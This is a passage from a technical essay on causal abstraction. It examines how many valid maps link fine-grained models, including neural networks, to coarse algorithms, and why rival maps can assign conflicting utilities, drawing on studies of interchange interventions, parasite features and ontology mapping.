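The bound still holds here. If nobody intervenes, the expected utility is 0.51 under the original map and 0.49 under the swapped one, a difference of exactly (0 + 0.02) × 1. Moving the lever to the right is worth 1 under the original map and 0 under the swapped one, but the two maps translate this action differently, so the bound for maps with the same ω doesn't apply.

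We could try to find the better map by collecting data. Each observation of the lever favours the original map if the lever is on the right and the swapped map if it is on the left. The natural rule is to go with the majority. In n observations, the share on the right typically varies by about 0.5/√n through chance alone. To see a difference of δ from one half, we need this variation to be smaller than δ, so n must be at least of order 1/δ². For a 95% chance of choosing correctly, n is about 0.68/δ²:

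| Lever on the right | δ | Error of the swapped map | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.2 | about 70 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.02 | about 6,800 |
| 50.1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | about 680,000 |

Experiments don't reduce this number. We learn nothing by setting the lever, because the signal follows it in the same way on both sides, and setting only the signal gives us one more observation of the lever.

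More data can even lead to the wrong map if the coarse model is only approximate. Suppose the coarse model gives a 51% chance that the lever is on the right, but on this panel it is there 49% of the time. The swapped map is then exact, and the original has an error of 0.02. The more observations we collect, the more certain we are to choose the map that reverses the stated preference.

### Testing the measures on simulated systems

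*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compares more than thirty measures of whether a coarse model is a valid account of a fine one. The researchers built ten simulated systems for which the right coarse description is known, including a gas of 128 particles summarised by the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, several electronic circuits and a small neural network compiled from a sorting program. For each system, they wrote the correct map by hand and then broke the model or the map in specific ways. In the gene network, for example, one broken map reads the coarse output from the wrong cells.

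The target was a normalised score of at most 0.10 for a valid abstraction and at least 0.15 for an invalid one. Measures based on interventions were best at separating the two. Measures that only compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content did not separate them reliably.

The Causal Abstraction Error averages the distance between the fine and coarse models' results over randomly drawn interventions. Computing it also involves disturbing fine variables that the map ignores, to check that they have no effect. One variant draws coarse interventions and finds matching fine ones, and the other starts from fine interventions. Both variants give zero error to the same maps, but their scores for other maps can differ.

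The researchers then constructed six subtle failures and ran each measure 100 times on the valid and invalid versions. Only the Causal Abstraction Error separated the valid versions from the invalid ones in all six cases. Interchange intervention accuracy, which is common in work on neural networks, did so in two.

Three of the six show what the choice of interventions can hide:

- **An inactive backup path.** The coarse model says that X affects Y only through M. In the broken system, Y also switches on when two ignored variables differ, which never happens unless someone disturbs them. Versions of the measure that leave ignored variables alone miss this fault.
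- **States that never occur naturally.** M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but natural inputs only produce 0 and 2. The correct coarse model has Y switch on when M is at least 2, and the broken one when M is at least 1. They disagree only at M = 1, so a test has to set M to 1 to expose the fault.
- **A wrong middle step.** In the fine model m = 2x and z = m + 3. The broken coarse model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, so z is 2x + 3 in both. A test of outputs alone finds nothing wrong, but a utility that depended on m would get the wrong expected value.

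The first case is important evidence for disturbing ignored variables, since most of the ten main systems have none to disturb.

About 30 interventions were enough to tell valid from invalid abstractions in most systems, though the gas needed more. Rare faults also take more to find, on the order of 1/p interventions for a fault that shows up in a fraction p of cases. One coarse model of the sorting network was wrong only when the first item in the list was the smallest, which has probability 1/ℓ for a list of ℓ items. The number of interventions needed for a 95% chance of detecting this fault grew in proportion to ℓ, for lists of 2 to 15 items. For the dam, detecting a one-in-a-million chance of collapse would take millions of simulated years.

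A low score would not rule out the swapped labels on the control panel. The study's rule for drawing coarse interventions always sets at least one variable. With two variables, it sets the signal alone a quarter of the time, the only case in which the swapped map is wrong. Measured by total variation, the average error is a quarter of 2δ, or δ/2. The swapped map would therefore meet the 0.10 threshold even if the lever were on the right 70% of the time.

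The benchmark compares valid abstractions with broken ones, never one valid map with another, so it doesn't test this kind of case. The researchers acknowledge that their measure evaluates a map already proposed, and that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. They supplied one correct map for each system, including the neural network, and did not search for others.

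## How many valid maps have been found in neural networks

So far, the competing maps have come from small systems invented to make a point. Neural networks are the best available place to check whether such maps also occur in systems that nobody designed to have them. Climate scientists and neuroscientists have to estimate their fine models from measurements, and can carry out only a few of the interventions that matter. With a neural network, researchers know every equation in the fine model, and can read any neuron's activation (the number it passes on), set it to another value and run the network again on the same input. If the network is very small, they can list all the candidate maps and test each one.

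### Testing a map by swapping activations

Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and has learned to output their XOR. Let the coarse model be an algorithm that computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both statements are true. A candidate map might read the value of "A or B" from a particular neuron.

To test this map, we run the network on one input, the source, and record the neuron's activation. We then run the network on another input, the base, with the neuron set to the recorded activation. We make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. For example, if the base is (0,0) and the source is (1,0), the swap makes "A or B" true, and "not both" is still true, so the algorithm outputs 1. If the map is right, the network should also output 1, although it normally outputs 0 for (0,0).

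Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree:

IIA = (base–source pairs with matching outputs) / (all base–source pairs).

Two binary inputs have four possible combinations of values, which make 16 ordered pairs. A map is perfect if its IIA is 1 for every intermediate variable. Large networks have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs.

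A perfect IIA score is a weaker condition than exactness. The test inserts only activations that some input produces, compares only final outputs, and never disturbs neurons outside the map. These limits help explain why IIA detected two of the six subtle faults in the benchmark of simulated systems.

### Every valid map in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks on logic gates and searched them exhaustively for valid explanations in two ways. The first search starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its variables, accepting a map if its IIA is perfect. The second starts from a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when the rest is deleted, and looks for ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate.

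Their main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect maps, without counting nested maps separately. They also found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

Carrying a utility down to the network becomes a problem when several maps lead to the same algorithm. If two maps lead to different algorithms, a utility stated on the variables of one algorithm may not apply to the other. The 159 maps lead to only two algorithms, so at least 80 of them lead to the same one.

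In another of their XOR networks, one algorithm can fit the same neurons in two ways. Two neurons in the first hidden layer each have three levels of activation: high for (0,0), medium when exactly one input is 1, and low for (1,1). To read a neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold. An activation above the threshold means "not both inputs are 1" if the threshold lies between low and medium, and "neither input is 1" if it lies between medium and high.

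One valid reading takes "not both" from the first neuron, with a threshold of −0.003, and "neither" from the second, with a threshold of 0.693. Another takes "neither" from the first neuron, with a threshold of 0.321, and "not both" from the second, with a threshold of 0.230. Under both readings, the network uses the same algorithm, outputting 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, but the neurons for the two variables are swapped.

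### How the counts change with size and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Between the smallest and largest networks, the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The plotted counts leave out networks in which a search found nothing.

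Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations decreased significantly as gates were added, up to four gates, after which the changes were no longer statistically significant. They had expected the decrease because a network with more tasks has fewer spare neurons for each one. Adding noise to the training inputs had no significant effect on the number of perfect maps.

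They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits, if it has any. This suggests that larger networks also have more than one valid circuit, but the figure is not a count of maps for a single algorithm.

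Some of the counts are underestimates. The circuit search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network, and it never read one gate from several neurons together. It also always let 1 stand for the higher activations, so it left out swaps of 0 and 1, which can reverse a utility.

Méloux and colleagues say they leave out trivial variations, such as negated gates, when they start from an algorithm. But their full list for one XOR network seems to include some. The list has four formulas with twelve maps in total. The second formula is the first with 0 and 1 swapped in both intermediate variables, and the fourth is the third with the same swap. If we don't count the swapped versions separately, there are two formulas and six maps.

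### Adding a utility to the maps

Méloux and colleagues count maps but do not combine them with utilities, nor do the other network studies in this section. Their results therefore show how often a network has several valid maps, but not how often those maps give conflicting values. We can work out part of the answer from their test setup.

Two exact maps to the same algorithm always give the same utility to a run in which nobody intervenes. The researchers fix how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's inputs, and the algorithm is deterministic, so it has exactly one state for each input. Any exact map must send the network's state on that input to that one state. The kitchen and hall lamps could disagree without any intervention because nothing fixed which switch was "the switch".

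The maps can still conflict when someone changes activations inside the network. In the XOR network with twelve listed maps, "not both" comes from the second neuron of the first hidden layer, while "A or B" can come from either the first or the third. Suppose the utility is 1 when "A or B" is true and 0 otherwise.

| State of the network | "A or B" is the first neuron | "A or B" is the third neuron |
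|---|---|---|
| Input (0,0), no intervention | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1,0), no intervention | 1 | 1 |
| Input (0,0), first neuron set as for (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| Input (0,0), third neuron set as for (1,0) | 0 | 1 |

The two maps rank the last two states in opposite orders. Both have perfect IIA, but neither is exact if we allow interventions on either the first or the third neuron. Setting the third neuron to its value for (1,0) changes the output to 1, as the third-neuron map predicts. The first-neuron map leaves out the third neuron, so it wrongly predicts that the output stays at 0. The third-neuron map is wrong in the same way if we set the first neuron instead.

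Each map passes because IIA tests it only on the map's own interventions, just as each pairing of the four voters was valid for its own list of interventions. A test that also disturbed the neurons a map ignores would reject both maps here, so we can't tell from the IIA results how many of the 159 maps would pass it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that IIA doesn't fully implement causal abstraction. They suggest requiring a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

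### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Larger networks often spread a concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

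Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
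- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations in any layer identify the input, so a sufficiently complex alignment map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them and store it in one new coordinate. If someone changes that coordinate, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore determines the output, and the rest of the network only has to produce it.

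The proof works for any placement of the algorithm's variables that respects the order of the layers. If a variable could go in either of two layers, there is a perfect map for each placement, so one algorithm can have several perfect maps in the same network.

Sutter and colleagues call this existence proof a form of extreme overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so they used two tasks to test whether this is possible.

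In the simpler task, a small network receives four vectors and must classify whether the first two and the last two are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With linear alignment maps, IIA for the natural algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even in untrained networks with random weights. However, for an algorithm that first copies the first vector, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that this was because the non-linear map was too small.

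The other task uses language models. In "Anna and Ben were in the shop. Ben gave the book to", the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABBA, as they do here, or ABAB. Sutter and colleagues tested open language models from the Pythia suite, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task during training. Yet with non-linear maps, IIA was 100% in models of every size before training, with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because the untrained models don't solve the task.

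The largest model started to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex maps had almost perfect IIA throughout training, including before that point. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't justify this intuition formally.

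When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low. What the maps had learned was specific to the training names, so the 100% figure holds only for those names. Sutter and colleagues suggest that an alignment should have to generalise before anyone treats it as an explanation of the network.

If someone assigned a utility to the ABBA variable in an untrained model, the pulled-back utility would still be correct on ordinary sentences with familiar names. We would learn little about the model from this, because the alignment map, rather than the model, detects the pattern.

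### Parasite features

A linear alignment map has much less freedom, but it can still connect unrelated parts of a network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) construct such connections from two directions in a layer's activations. One direction separates the inputs into two classes, and shifting the activations along the other changes the output. The network doesn't normally use the first direction to control the second.

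Suppose a language model has to continue "The woman next to the counter" with "is" or "are". One coordinate, g, records the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Another, v, controls the verb. The model outputs a singular verb if v is below −0.5 and a plural one if v is above 0.5. All the subjects are singular, so v is −1 for every sentence.

Now define new coordinates z₁ = g and z₂ = v − g. This is an invertible linear map, since g = z₁ and v = z₁ + z₂. We can use it to make gender appear to control the verb:

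1. Start with a masculine sentence, where g = −1 and v = −1. In the new coordinates, z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0.
2. Replace z₁ with its value from a feminine sentence, which is +1, and leave z₂ at 0.
3. Convert back. Now g = 1 and v = 1, so the model chooses a plural verb.

If we copy z₁ from a masculine sentence into a feminine one, v falls from −1 to −3 and the verb stays singular. Copying it between two sentences of the same gender changes nothing. The alignment map defines z₂ as the difference between two unrelated quantities, which makes the swaps between genders behave as though the model had a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

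The construction works when a swap between classes moves v far enough to cross the threshold, while variation within a class doesn't. Let t be the threshold, m the largest distance of v from zero, and c the smallest distance of g from zero. Sutter and colleagues require

gap / spread > (m + t) / 2c,

where "gap" is the smallest distance between any sentence's v and the nearest threshold, and "spread" is the largest difference in g between two sentences of the same class. If g varied between 0.9 and 1.1 on either side of zero, the left side would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the right side would be 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83, so the condition would hold.

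Their theorem is that the algorithm and the network then match for every pair of inputs. This also requires the network to give the algorithm's output when nobody intervenes, which isn't one of the listed conditions. Copying a sentence's own value into it changes nothing, so no alignment map can correct a wrong output in that case. In the gender example, the model normally continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", while the false rule predicts "are", so the map isn't exact if doing nothing is an allowed intervention.

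### Parasite features in trained language models

Sutter and colleagues looked for the gender rule in the language model Pythia-1B. They compared rotations, the usual choice in distributed alignment search, with slightly more flexible maps that rotate the activations and then apply any invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. The more flexible maps had strong effects on the verb and did better than rotations.

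They repeated the experiment on two other models and measured the average change in the log odds of the intended verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map scored 2.83 and the best rotation scored 2.03, which multiply the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map had similar best scores, 2.46 and 2.53. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations also found parasite features in GPT-2 Medium, but they prove that rotations can do so in principle, under stricter conditions.

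The addition experiment is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, carries a one and gets 91. In a benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers had suggested that a model might have a similar "carry" variable. If we replace this variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, the answer should become 81.

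Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, solves more than 99% of these problems. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Several checks suggest that what they found was a parasite feature:

- **Separate directions.** One direction distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. In a comparison case where the model really does match verbs to singular and plural subjects, the two directions could line up.
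- **Removing the feature.** When Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional space that the map used, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average.
- **Changing the answer by other amounts.** They trained the maps to use the carry signal to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, although carrying a one should never change an answer by, say, 7.

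The third check is the most informative, because if the same kind of map can make a carry appear to change the answer by any of these numbers, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries ones in this way. The removal test is less conclusive, because other parts of a language model can sometimes make up for a missing one. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model may still have a real carry variable, stored in a form that linear maps can't detect.

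This problem is different from having several maps, since a map could be parasitic even if it were the only one that passed the test. But parasite features can increase the number of maps that pass, because each suitable pair of directions gives another way to connect the network to an algorithm.

### The argument over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already disagreed about a similar case. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping activations can create an "interpretability illusion". *Parasite Features* describes their example, which combines two directions. The first separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant and doesn't separate the inputs, but it can affect the output. Moving along a line between the two changes the output, as if the network used the first direction. Makelov and colleagues considered this explanation unfaithful because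 it relies on a direction that later layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this isn't necessarily a fault. A network may represent a concept in one layer along a direction that the next layer only partly responds to. An intervention on the real concept would then also move the activations in ways that don't affect later layers. They also argued that some illusions may come from how researchers evaluate the maps, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

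Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues, in their reply, also defended distributed alignment search on practical grounds, because its explanations still let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think this resolves the dispute by making clear what the explanation is for. By that standard, it may not matter if several explanations are valid, as long as each is useful.

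Sutter and colleagues answer that parasite features don't depend on a direction that the network ignores. Gender, for example, may matter elsewhere in the model even though it doesn't determine whether a verb is singular or plural. They call the combination of the two directions unfaithful because the directions are causally unrelated.

The practical defence works better for controlling outputs than for valuing what happens inside a network. Suppose someone assigned utility 1 to "the model carries a one" and used the map from the addition experiment. They could make the model answer 39 to 18 + 11 by inserting the carry value from another sum. Under the map, this would be a successful carry, so the pulled-back utility would be 1. But if the feature is parasitic, the intervention only added 10 to the answer without making the model carry a one.

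## Choosing a map by its structure

We could try to choose between valid maps with a rule that uses only the two models and the maps between them. Such a rule might prefer maps that don't mix variables, or maps with short descriptions. Then we wouldn't have to find out what the person who stated the utility meant. De Blanc set out requirements for such a rule in 2011, but two of them conflict when the coarse model has a symmetry.

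### De Blanc's requirements

The agent that de Blanc considers replaces an old world model with a new one and needs a map φ from new states to old ones. He lists three requirements:

1. The structure of the two models determines φ, and the labels of the states make no difference.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same apart from the labels of their states, φ is an isomorphism, a relabelling that turns one into the other.
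3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

He admits that the second requirement may seem irrelevant, since an agent doesn't need to replace a model with a copy of itself. He keeps it as a special case of the third requirement, which matters because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

To see the conflict, take any rule that receives a fine model L and a coarse model H and returns one map τ. Let σ be the permutation of coarse states in an automorphism of H, and suppose it moves at least one state. Now rename the coarse states according to σ and apply the rule again. If the rule meets the first requirement, it must return the old map with the names changed, which is σ∘τ. But renaming the states of H by σ gives H again, because σ is an automorphism. The rule has the same input as before, so it must return τ. Therefore

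σ∘τ = τ.

This means σ(τ(x)) = τ(x) for every fine state x, so τ can only reach coarse states that σ leaves in place. A surjective τ reaches every coarse state, including those that σ moves, so no surjective map satisfies the equation. Every isomorphism is surjective, so if the two models are isomorphic and have a symmetry, no φ can meet both requirements.

Suppose an agent's only action moves it back and forth between two rooms, A and B, and its sensor gives the same reading in both. Its utility is 1 in A and 0 in B. It then adopts a new model with rooms C and D that work in the same way. One isomorphism sends C to A and D to B, and the other sends C to B and D to A. The structure of the models gives no reason to prefer either.

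De Blanc allows φ to be random, and the map that sends C and D each to A or B with probability 1/2 meets the first requirement. But it isn't an isomorphism, which would send each state to a single state with certainty. It also makes the agent indifferent between the new rooms, because both are worth 1/2. On de Blanc's error score, where lower is better, each isomorphism scores 0 and the random map scores 4 ln 2, or about 2.8. His hill-climbing search starts from random values, so the isomorphism it found would depend on chance.

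His corridor example avoids the conflict because he keeps the meanings of the sensor and motor symbols fixed, so the corridor has no symmetry. We could also avoid it by having the rule return a set of maps. The set containing both isomorphisms doesn't depend on the labels, but it gives the agent two utilities instead of one.

### Four simple criteria

Many rival maps differ by more than a symmetry, so a structural rule might still remove some of them. The table shows which map remains when four criteria are applied to pairs of exact maps from earlier sections.

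| Criterion | Two coins: plain or XOR map | Four voters: two pairings | Kitchen or hall lamp | Panel: labels 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | Plain | Both | Both | Both |
| Exactness for every hard intervention | Plain | Neither | Both | Both |
| Shortest description | Plain | Both | Kitchen | Both |
| Lowest error on the original interventions | Both | Both | Both | Both |

The last row is simple: exact maps all have an error of 0, so they tie. The other rows need some explanation.

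*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) uses a definition of **constructiveness** in which each coarse variable has its own group of fine variables. The XOR map (Z₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂, Z₂ = X₂) fails because X₂ affects both coarse variables. The voter pairings and the lamp maps all pass, each with its own grouping.

But this result depends on the variables we use for the coins. If we describe them with Y₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂ and Y₂ = X₂, the XOR map is constructive and the plain map isn't. With U = Z₁, two coins that both show 1 are worth 1 if we start from the X's and 0 if we start from the Y's. Constructiveness therefore helps us choose a map only if we have a reason to prefer one set of variables. For real coins we do, since someone can turn over the first coin without touching the second.

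**More interventions.** If only a few interventions are allowed, even the arrows of the coarse model can be wrong. *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives an example in which τ is still an exact transformation after we remove a causal relation from the coarse model. Adding interventions rules out such models, and it also rules out the XOR map, which fails when someone sets X₁ alone. But adding every hard intervention rules out all the voter maps, because none of them can translate "make voter 3 vote yes". The two lamps and the two labellings of the panel pass however many hard interventions we add.

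*Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* considers two researchers who each study a different cause of the same outcome and want to build a shared coarse model. It proves that, under fairly weak conditions, infinitely many shared models fit both researchers' single-cause findings but disagree about the effects of setting both causes together. Suppose each cause is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one candidate model, the outcome is good with probability 0.5 whatever the causes are. In another, the probability is 0.8 when the causes are equal and 0.2 when they differ. A researcher who sets only one cause would find a probability of 0.5 under either model. Setting both causes to 1 would distinguish the models, because the probability of a good outcome would be 0.5 under the first and 0.8 under the second.

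Here both the coarse model and the map to it are in doubt. One remedy is to assume that the two effects add. In the paper's example, a year in a neighbourhood that is one standard deviation worse lowers adult earnings by about 0.5%, and a year with a teacher who is one standard deviation better raises them by about 1.3%. Eighteen years in the worse neighbourhood then lower earnings by about 9%, and it takes about seven years with the better teacher to make up for this. If good teachers had less effect in poor neighbourhoods, it would take more years, but both single-cause studies could still be correct, so the assumption needs its own evidence. The researchers also have to tell each other the effects they measured, and not only how much variation their own cause leaves unexplained, because that variation mixes the other cause with noise.

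**Shortest description.** The kitchen map has the shorter description, because the hall map also has to merge the "low" and "high" settings of its switch. But this advantage comes from how we recorded the hall switch. If we had used two variables, one for on or off and one for low or high, the hall map wouldn't need to merge anything.

Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest of the many explanations they found in small neural networks. They question whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments.

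### Linear maps

Another option is to restrict the form of the map. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and so are the coarse variables Z₁ and Z₂. People may do nothing or set both variables. For any angle θ, the rotation

Z₁ = X₁ cos θ + X₂ sin θ, Z₂ = −X₁ sin θ + X₂ cos θ

is an exact map, because rotating two such variables gives two more of the same kind. Requiring the map to be linear therefore leaves infinitely many candidates. If we also require it to be constructive, eight remain. Z₁ can come from either fine variable, with either sign, and Z₂ comes from the other one, again with either sign. With U = Z₁, a state's value could be x₁, −x₁, x₂ or −x₂. Allowing interventions on single variables doesn't reduce the number further, since all eight maps are exact for those as well.

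A restriction of this kind is essential for neural networks, because an unrestricted alignment map can perfectly match almost any network to any algorithm for its task. Sutter and colleagues describe three hypotheses about how networks store concepts: in individual neurons, in linear subspaces of a layer's activations, or in arbitrary non-linear ways. Each hypothesis justifies a different class of maps, with constructive maps suiting the first and linear alignment maps the second. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

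Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a map in exchange for a better fit. They compare this problem to an earlier dispute over probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. A complex probe can memorise the answers instead of finding something that the network uses. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as correcting for memorisation or favouring probes with short descriptions, but never settled the dispute. Linear maps can be unfaithful too, since the parasite features that researchers found in language models came from linear maps.

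### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning starts from an effect someone wants to explain and merges the fine-grained states that influence it in the same way. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed the method in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) for images that influence a behaviour, such as whether a person or a neuron responds.

In their main example, one hidden coin produces a vertical bar in an image when it comes up heads, and a second coin determines whether the image contains a horizontal bar. Heads on the first coin and the presence of a horizontal bar both make the behaviour more likely. Vertical bars therefore predict the behaviour, but drawing one on an image doesn't affect it, because the drawing doesn't change the coin.

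Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar and 0.3 if the first coin is heads. We can then sort the images in two ways:

| Image | Probability when we observe it | Probability when we create it |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Observation gives four classes, while manipulation gives two, which Chalupka and colleagues call the causal partition. They define the visual cause C as any variable whose values correspond one-to-one to those two classes.

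The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that images in the same observational class almost always belong to the same causal class. We can therefore learn the causal partition by testing one image from each observational class. Exceptions require a numerical coincidence. If the horizontal bar and the coin each added 0.4 to the probability, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5 but causal probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

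Once we have chosen the target behaviour, this method determines which fine states to merge, but not how to label the resulting classes. C = 1 could mean that there is a horizontal bar or that there isn't. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes the values of the coarse variable as simply the classes of fine states. We could label each class with its effect, 0.25 or 0.75, but then we need to know which value of the behaviour means "responds". If we swap the behaviour's labels, these two numbers swap too.

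The part of the image that only predicts the behaviour is even less certain. Chalupka and colleagues represent it with a second variable, S, which distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. They prove that C and S together contain all the information in the image about the behaviour, and that no other variable can do this with less entropy, a measure of how much information a variable carries. But they number the classes within each causal class in an arbitrary order, so S = 1 could mean "no vertical bar" in images without a horizontal bar and "vertical bar" in images with one. This is the XOR map again. It has the same entropy as the natural choice, so minimising entropy doesn't exclude it.

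Which map is preferred also depends largely on the choice of target. Suppose forcing the four voters to vote (1,1,0,0) causes a quarrel, but forcing (1,0,0,1) does not. If quarrels are the target, this result favours the pairing 12|34 over 13|24. Under 13|24, each pair has one yes vote in both cases, so the map merges two states with different effects, whereas 12|34 separates them. But neither of the original models contained a variable for quarrels. If the target is who wins, the classes depend only on the number of yes votes, and the pairing doesn't matter. Similarly, someone who chooses "light in the kitchen" as the target has already said which lamp they mean. Beckers and Halpern make the related point that which differences an abstraction can treat as inessential may well depend on the application.

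Real data often require further assumptions. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) assumes a finite number of coarse states so that clustering methods can find them. If an effect changed gradually with age, for example, any finite number of classes would group together people for whom the effect differs, and researchers would also have to choose how many classes to use.

### Embedding the coarse model in the fine one

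D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, propose a condition on maps that they learn from data. The semantic embedding principle requires a second map, β, from coarse states back to fine ones, such that

τ(β(y)) = y for every coarse state y.

If we translate a coarse state into the fine model and back, we must recover the same state. This isn't required when we start from a fine state, so τ can lose detail.

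In a finite model, any surjective τ satisfies the principle, because we can let β send each coarse state to one of the fine states that τ maps to it. The principle therefore rules out the constant map but allows both lamps, all three pairings of the voters and both labellings of the panel.

The version for linear maps is stricter. D'Acunto and colleagues write the map as z = Vᵀx, where x lists the fine variables and V is a matrix of weights, and use V to map z back to the fine variables. Recovering z then requires VᵀV = I, so the columns of V must have length 1 and be perpendicular. For example, Z = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 meets this requirement, because embedding z gives (z/√2, z/√2), which maps back to z. The plain total X₁ + X₂ fails, because embedding z as (z, z) and adding gives 2z. The general principle would allow the total, since we could embed z as (z/2, z/2). D'Acunto and colleagues call their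 choice convenient, partly because it preserves the geometry of the coarse states.

The linear version fixes the scale of the coarse variables but not their signs. D'Acunto and colleagues apply it to normal variables with mean 0 and look for the V that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coarse distribution and the translated fine one. Up to a constant, this is

trace[(VᵀΣ_L V)⁻¹ Σ_H] + log det(VᵀΣ_L V),

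where Σ_L and Σ_H are the fine and coarse covariance matrices. V appears in this formula only as VᵀΣ_L V, so replacing it with −V changes nothing. D'Acunto and colleagues note that both V and −V reach the minimum, and they acknowledge that the best solution isn't unique and may not be the true abstraction. If U = Z₁, these two solutions rank every pair of fine states with different values in opposite orders.

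There can be more than two solutions. If the coarse variables are uncorrelated, we can reverse the sign of each separately, which gives eight versions of V for three variables. Correlations reduce the number, because reversing only one of two correlated variables changes the sign of their correlation. But we can always reverse all of them. Interventions wouldn't rule out this full reversal in a linear model with normal noise of mean 0, since we can treat "set Z₁ to 2" as "set Z₁ to −2". A non-zero mean could rule it out, because −V would predict the wrong mean, but D'Acunto and colleagues use variables with mean 0.

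Their method also needs at least some prior knowledge of which fine variables belong to which coarse ones. In their brain example, the fine variables are regions and the coarse variables are lobes, so anatomy supplies the grouping. They report good results on simulated and brain data with different amounts of this knowledge. The principle alone doesn't determine the grouping. In the example with two independent normal variables, every rotation satisfies VᵀV = I and has a divergence of 0. Knowing that Z₁ comes from X₁ and Z₂ from X₂ reduces the infinite family to four maps, which differ only in their signs.

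### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for summary variables that different world models must share. Wentworth and Lorell are interested in translation, for example between people and AI systems or between old and new scientific theories. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent (unobserved) variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

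They define two conditions on a latent Λ:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

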